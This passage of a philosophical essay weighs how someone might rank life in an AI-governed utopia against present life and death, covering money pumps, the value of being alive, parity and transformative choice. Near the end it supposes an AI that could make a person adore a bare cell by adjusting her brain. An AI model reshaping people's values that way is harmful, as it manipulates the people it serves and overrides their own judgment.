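So Irene might change her mind if someone told her who would still need her, and Colin might change his if someone offered him a constitution, but neither argument would work on the other person.

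The test can also expose a false explanation. Suppose a third person says, as Colin does, that he objects to the lack of consent, but still ranks U last after a free vote. Then consent can't be his only reason, and he may be trying to make a fear of change sound more respectable. Dietrich and List use the term "ex post rationalization" for defending a choice with good reasons that didn't motivate it.

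However, changing one feature at a time can miss a reason for the ranking. Suppose a woman values the comfort and company in U at 4, having nothing necessary to do at −6, and the lack of consent at −6. With death at 0, U is worth −8 to her. Removing either fault alone raises U only to −2, which is still below death, so neither fault seems to matter. Removing both raises it to 4, which is above death. An interviewer should therefore try changing features in pairs, and should ask how much each change improves U as well as whether it changes the ranking.

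Adding up weights also assumes that each feature counts for the same amount whatever the others are, which Dietrich and List call separability. This doesn't hold for Irene, because whether she wants a long life depends on what she would do with it. A thousand years counts against U if she has nothing useful to do, but she would be delighted to have a thousand years as a midwife.

These answers are also about imaginary worlds, and people may be wrong about what would change their minds. For example, Irene may find after a month as a midwife in U that she still hates it.

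### Going round in a circle

A person's reasons for ranking the options in a certain way may explain the ranking without justifying it. Dietrich and List give the example of a politician who supports invading a country because it would make oil cheap. That explains his preference, but hardly anyone would think it justifies an invasion. A justified ranking has to rest on considerations that ought to count, with weights that are at least acceptable. It should also be consistent, compare only things that can be compared, and rest on enough knowledge of the options.

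All six orderings of U, P and D are consistent, but a circle, such as preferring U to P, P to D and D to U, is not. *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out step by step how a dealer could use a money pump on someone with such preferences. Suppose she holds a ticket for U:

1. The dealer offers her a ticket for D in exchange. She prefers D to U, so she accepts.
2. He offers her a ticket for P in exchange for D. She prefers P to D, so she accepts.
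3. He offers to return her ticket for U if she gives him P and $20. She prefers U to P by more than $20, so she accepts.

She has now paid $20 for the ticket she started with, and he can begin again.

The main reply is that she can avoid this if she knows what he will offer, by reasoning backwards from the last trade. She would accept that trade, so taking P at the second step would leave her with U and $20 less. She prefers D to that, so she accepts the first trade, refuses the second and keeps her $20. This leaves her with a ticket for death, although she would rather have present life.

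A cleverer dealer can still take her money. He again gives her a ticket for U, but this time he tells her that he will make up to three offers and stop as soon as she accepts one. In the first, she pays him $20 and keeps U. In the second, she swaps U for P. In the third, she swaps U for D. She would accept the third offer if they reached it, so refusing the second would leave her with D. She prefers P to D, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first would therefore leave her with P, and she would rather have U and $20 less. So she pays him $20 to keep a ticket that she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

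Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, questions whether being open to exploitation proves that a person is irrational. She could avoid exploitation by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that decision. But he argues that rationality doesn't require this, because it applies to each action separately rather than to the whole plan. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, criticize arguments that rely on reasoning backwards for assuming that a person would keep acting rationally even after making an irrational choice. The second dealer's scheme needs a weaker assumption, because accepting any offer ends the trading.

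The circle would be a problem even without a dealer. If someone offered her all three options at once, she would have a reason to reject whichever she picked.

She might reply that her preferences are not circular, because she means different things by "death". Dying to escape a machine's care might seem to her a brave protest, while dying instead of continuing an ordinary life would be a waste. She can then rank four options from best to worst: death as a protest, U, P, and death as a waste. But *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that if people could divide options however they liked, they could make any set of choices look consistent. It allows a distinction only where a person can rationally care about it. The difference between a protest and a waste seems to pass this test, but she must then say whether she prefers the protest to present life. If she does, she no longer prefers present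 life to every kind of death.

If she can't find such a distinction, she is probably judging each pair by whatever that comparison brings to mind. She should write down everything that matters to her about the three options and consider the whole list whenever she compares two of them. She may then end up with any of the six orderings, including P > D > U.

### Whether death can be better for someone

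Some people think nobody can rank U against D, because a dead person is neither well off nor badly off. They argue that death can't be better for Irene if she won't be there to benefit.

We can avoid the problem by comparing lives. If Irene dies now, she will have lived forty years. If she goes to U, she will have lived the same forty years and many more. Both are lives that she would have, and one may be better for her than the other. To say that she would be better off dead is to say that the extra years would make her life worse as a whole. This doesn't require us to know anything about the condition of the dead. (It is harder to say whether life is better than never having existed, but everyone ranking U, P and D already exists.)

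It also matters whether simply being alive has any value. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought if we set aside everything that makes life better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". On his view, a life could be worth living even if it contained somewhat more bad than good. In *The Neutrality of Life*, Lee argues against this by asking how the value of being alive could depend on how long a person lives.

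Hardly anyone would choose an endless life of neutral experience, with no pleasure, knowledge or friends, over an excellent life of normal length. Yet the endless life would be better if each year of being alive added the same amount of value.

Suppose instead that every life gets the same fixed bonus. A bonus large enough to make a mildly bad life of 73 years worth living would also outweigh the same total badness packed into one minute. A life lasting only that minute would then be worth living, even though the minute would be about 38 million times as bad as an average minute of the mildly bad life.

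The best compromise is for the value to rise with length towards a ceiling *c*. If a life lasts *t* years and *n* is the number of years it takes to reach half of *c*, being alive is worth

*c* × *t*/(*t* + *n*).

Lee sets *n* at 73, which makes the endless grey life slightly better than a good life of 73 years. It also means that a one-year life can be worth living even if it is nearly twice as bad per year as the worst 73-year life worth living.

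These results are less damaging than the others. Lee defines the good life as exactly as good as the bad life is bad, so if the bad life is only mildly bad, the good one is only mildly good. A defender of Nagel could also choose a smaller *n*. If *n* is 10, the good life is worth about 1.76*c* and the endless grey one only *c*. But then a single year can be worth living even if it is about seven and a half times as bad as a year of the mildly bad life. Someone who values being alive might accept that. Lee's argument is very strong against the view that being alive is worth an enormous amount, but it seems compatible with the view that being alive has modest value.

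If Lee is right, a utopia with nothing Irene cared about, and nothing bad, would be exactly as good for her as dying now. If being alive has even a little value, the empty utopia would be better. So two people who agree on every detail of life in U could still disagree about whether it is better than death, because they disagree about Nagel's claim. The person who would choose a lava lake over death needs a much stronger claim than Nagel's. She can't defend it by saying life itself is good unless she also accepts some very strange consequences.

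### Options on a par

A person may also feel unable to say that U is better than P, worse than P, or equally good. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) describes a test for this using lemon sorbet and apple pie. Someone who tastes both may find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but she may still not find it tastier than the sorbet. If she doesn't, the original pie and sorbet can't have been equally tasty, because then the cream would have put the pie ahead.

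This small-improvement test can also distinguish a tie between U and P from a failure to rank them. Suppose a very good choir would make U better for a woman, but she still doesn't judge U with the choir to be better than P. Then U without the choir and P weren't equally good for her.

She has to judge all the options by the same standard, which here is how good each life would be for her. Otherwise she might judge the choir by how much she would enjoy it and present life by how much people need her in it.

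Many philosophers would conclude that U and P are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues that they may instead be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Two options on a par differ in value, but the difference doesn't favour either. *Hard Choices* points out that people decide between careers, or whether to have a family, for reasons, whereas they could only pick blindly if the options were incomparable.

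The small-improvement test can't establish parity alone. Chang grants that it is also consistent with vagueness, meaning that "better" has no sharp boundary. The case for comparability therefore relies on a "chaining" argument. A terrible enough version of U would be clearly worse than P, and a series of tiny improvements could turn it into U. If a single tiny improvement can't make comparable options incomparable, then U and P are comparable too.

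This resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that if "comparable" is vague, the chaining argument probably fails for the same reason as the heap argument. If it is precise, a single step could end comparability, and denying this assumes what the argument is meant to prove. This seems a serious objection, because nothing obvious rules out a last comparable version of U.

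Applying the test to U also raises a problem. The woman has tasted both the pie and the sorbet, but nobody has lived in U. She may be unmoved by the choir because U and P are on a par or because she has so little idea of what U would be like, and the test gives the same result in both cases.

If the two lives are on a par, a well-informed person who can't decide doesn't have to keep looking for a hidden fact that makes one better. Chang thinks such a person can give herself a reason to choose one life by committing to it. If so, two people with the same values could commit to different lives without either making a mistake.

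### Valuing a life that would change you

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we can't make some choices in the usual way. Suppose you can become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say it is wonderful but you can't understand it until you try. You don't know what it would be like, and since becoming a vampire changes what people want, you can't tell whether your friends' enthusiasm is relevant to you. Paul thinks that having a first child can be similar.

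Her argument, applied to U, runs roughly like this:

1. To choose rationally by what each life would be like for you, you must be able to judge how good it would be.
2. You can't know what living in U would be like until you have lived there.
3. Living there might also change what you care about most.
4. So you can't reliably judge its value beforehand, and you don't know whether to use your present values or the ones you would have later.
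5. So you can't choose rationally between U and P in this way.

The second step is too strong for some features of U. Nobody needs to have had malaria to know that it is better not to have it. The step is more plausible for growing up, working and falling in love in a world where nothing you do is needed. The argument also applies only to people whose rankings depend on what U would be like for them. Colin's ranking depends instead on the fact that nobody voted for the government. He already knows this, and a pleasant year there wouldn't change it.

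Irene's ranking depends much more on a prediction about her own experience. She knows what present life is like and, assuming there is no afterlife, being dead isn't like anything. Living in U is the only option she has to guess about, yet she is confident enough to prefer dying. If she is wrong, she might also be unable to correct the mistake, since once dead she can't find out that she would have liked U. So if she could leave U, she should want much better evidence before choosing death than before choosing to stay in P.

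Paul suggests that we can sometimes choose rationally by asking whether we want to find out what the new life is like and who we would become. A very curious person might choose U for that reason. But curiosity seems a weak reason to enter a place for a thousand years with no way to leave, and another person could just as reasonably not want to find out.

Richard Pettigrew replies to Paul in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He thinks we can treat ignorance of our own future values like ignorance of anything else. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she would value life in U at 90, a 30% chance that she would value it at 40 and a 20% chance that she would value it at −30. Its expected value to her is

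0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × (−30) = 51.

She can compare this with 60 for her present life and 0 for death. She doesn't need to know what U feels like, but she does need some grounds for the probabilities. Reports from people who had moved there would help.

To decide whose values should count, Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose someone has always valued life in the utopia (U) at −30 but would value it at 90 after living there, and would value present life at 60 throughout. How she ranks the two then depends on the weights.

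| Weight on past, present and future selves | Value of U | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9, 0 | −30 | P > D > U |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 18 | P > U > D |
| 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 78 | U > P > D |

Pettigrew allows people to weight their past, present and future selves differently, and a person might reasonably give more weight to the selves with whom she shares more memories and concerns. Her past selves may deserve some weight, for example if she spent her twenties caring for a project that U would end. Pettigrew also has to assume that different selves can use the same scale, so that 90 means as much to the woman in U as it would to the woman choosing.

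This is a good reply to the claim that we can't choose rationally at all, but it is more worrying if the AI can influence the future self. If an AI could make anyone adore a bare cell, her future self would give the cell a score of 90 too, and with enough weight on that future self, she ought to move in. The weights should therefore depend on how her values would change. A future self who loves U because she made friends there should count for more than one who loves it because somebody adjusted her brain. When people become content after adapting, as some patients do, their contentment alone doesn't show which kind of change took place.

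### Whether an informed ranking needs a defence

Suppose Irene's ranking passes every test. She has no circular preferences, can compare the options and has visited U for several years. She still says she would rather die than live there without being needed. Does she have to defend this?

Subjectivists say no. They think that what is good for a person ultimately depends on what she wants, perhaps after she has corrected her mistakes. David Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to "the scratching of my finger". He thought we could call a preference unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief. A subjectivist can still tell Irene that she has misunderstood U, but has no grounds to correct her ranking once she understands it.

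Objectivists think that even an informed person can care about the wrong things. Dietrich and List use Immanuel Kant as their example, because he held that reason judges our aims as well as how we pursue them. In their model, an objectivist can limit which properties should count or how much weight each should have. An objectivist might tell Irene that friendship, music and health are worth having whether or not anybody needs her, and that she gives them too little weight.

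A well-known example from Derek Parfit supports the objectivists. He imagined a man who cares about pain as most people do, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. His preferences are stable, informed and consistent, but something still seems wrong with them. A subjectivist may answer that nobody is like this, or that the man would change his mind if he imagined Tuesday vividly enough. But if he wouldn't, it is hard to believe that he has no reason to avoid the agony.

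Irene isn't necessarily making a similar mistake. It is sensible to care about being needed, so the objectivist has to show that she cares about it too much. There may be no exact weight that everyone should give it. If an objectivist accepts that several weightings are reasonable, Irene and someone who loves U may both be right about their own lives. Subjectivists would agree, but for a different reason.

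The dispute matters more when a person's ranking is about what should happen to everyone. Dietrich and List mention the idea of public reason, that people should defend their public choices with reasons others can accept. Colin may choose for himself without persuading anybody, but if he wants to prevent U for everyone, he owes a reason to the patients it would cure. They might accept that a government needs the people's consent, but the fact that he would rather be dead gives them no reason to stay ill.
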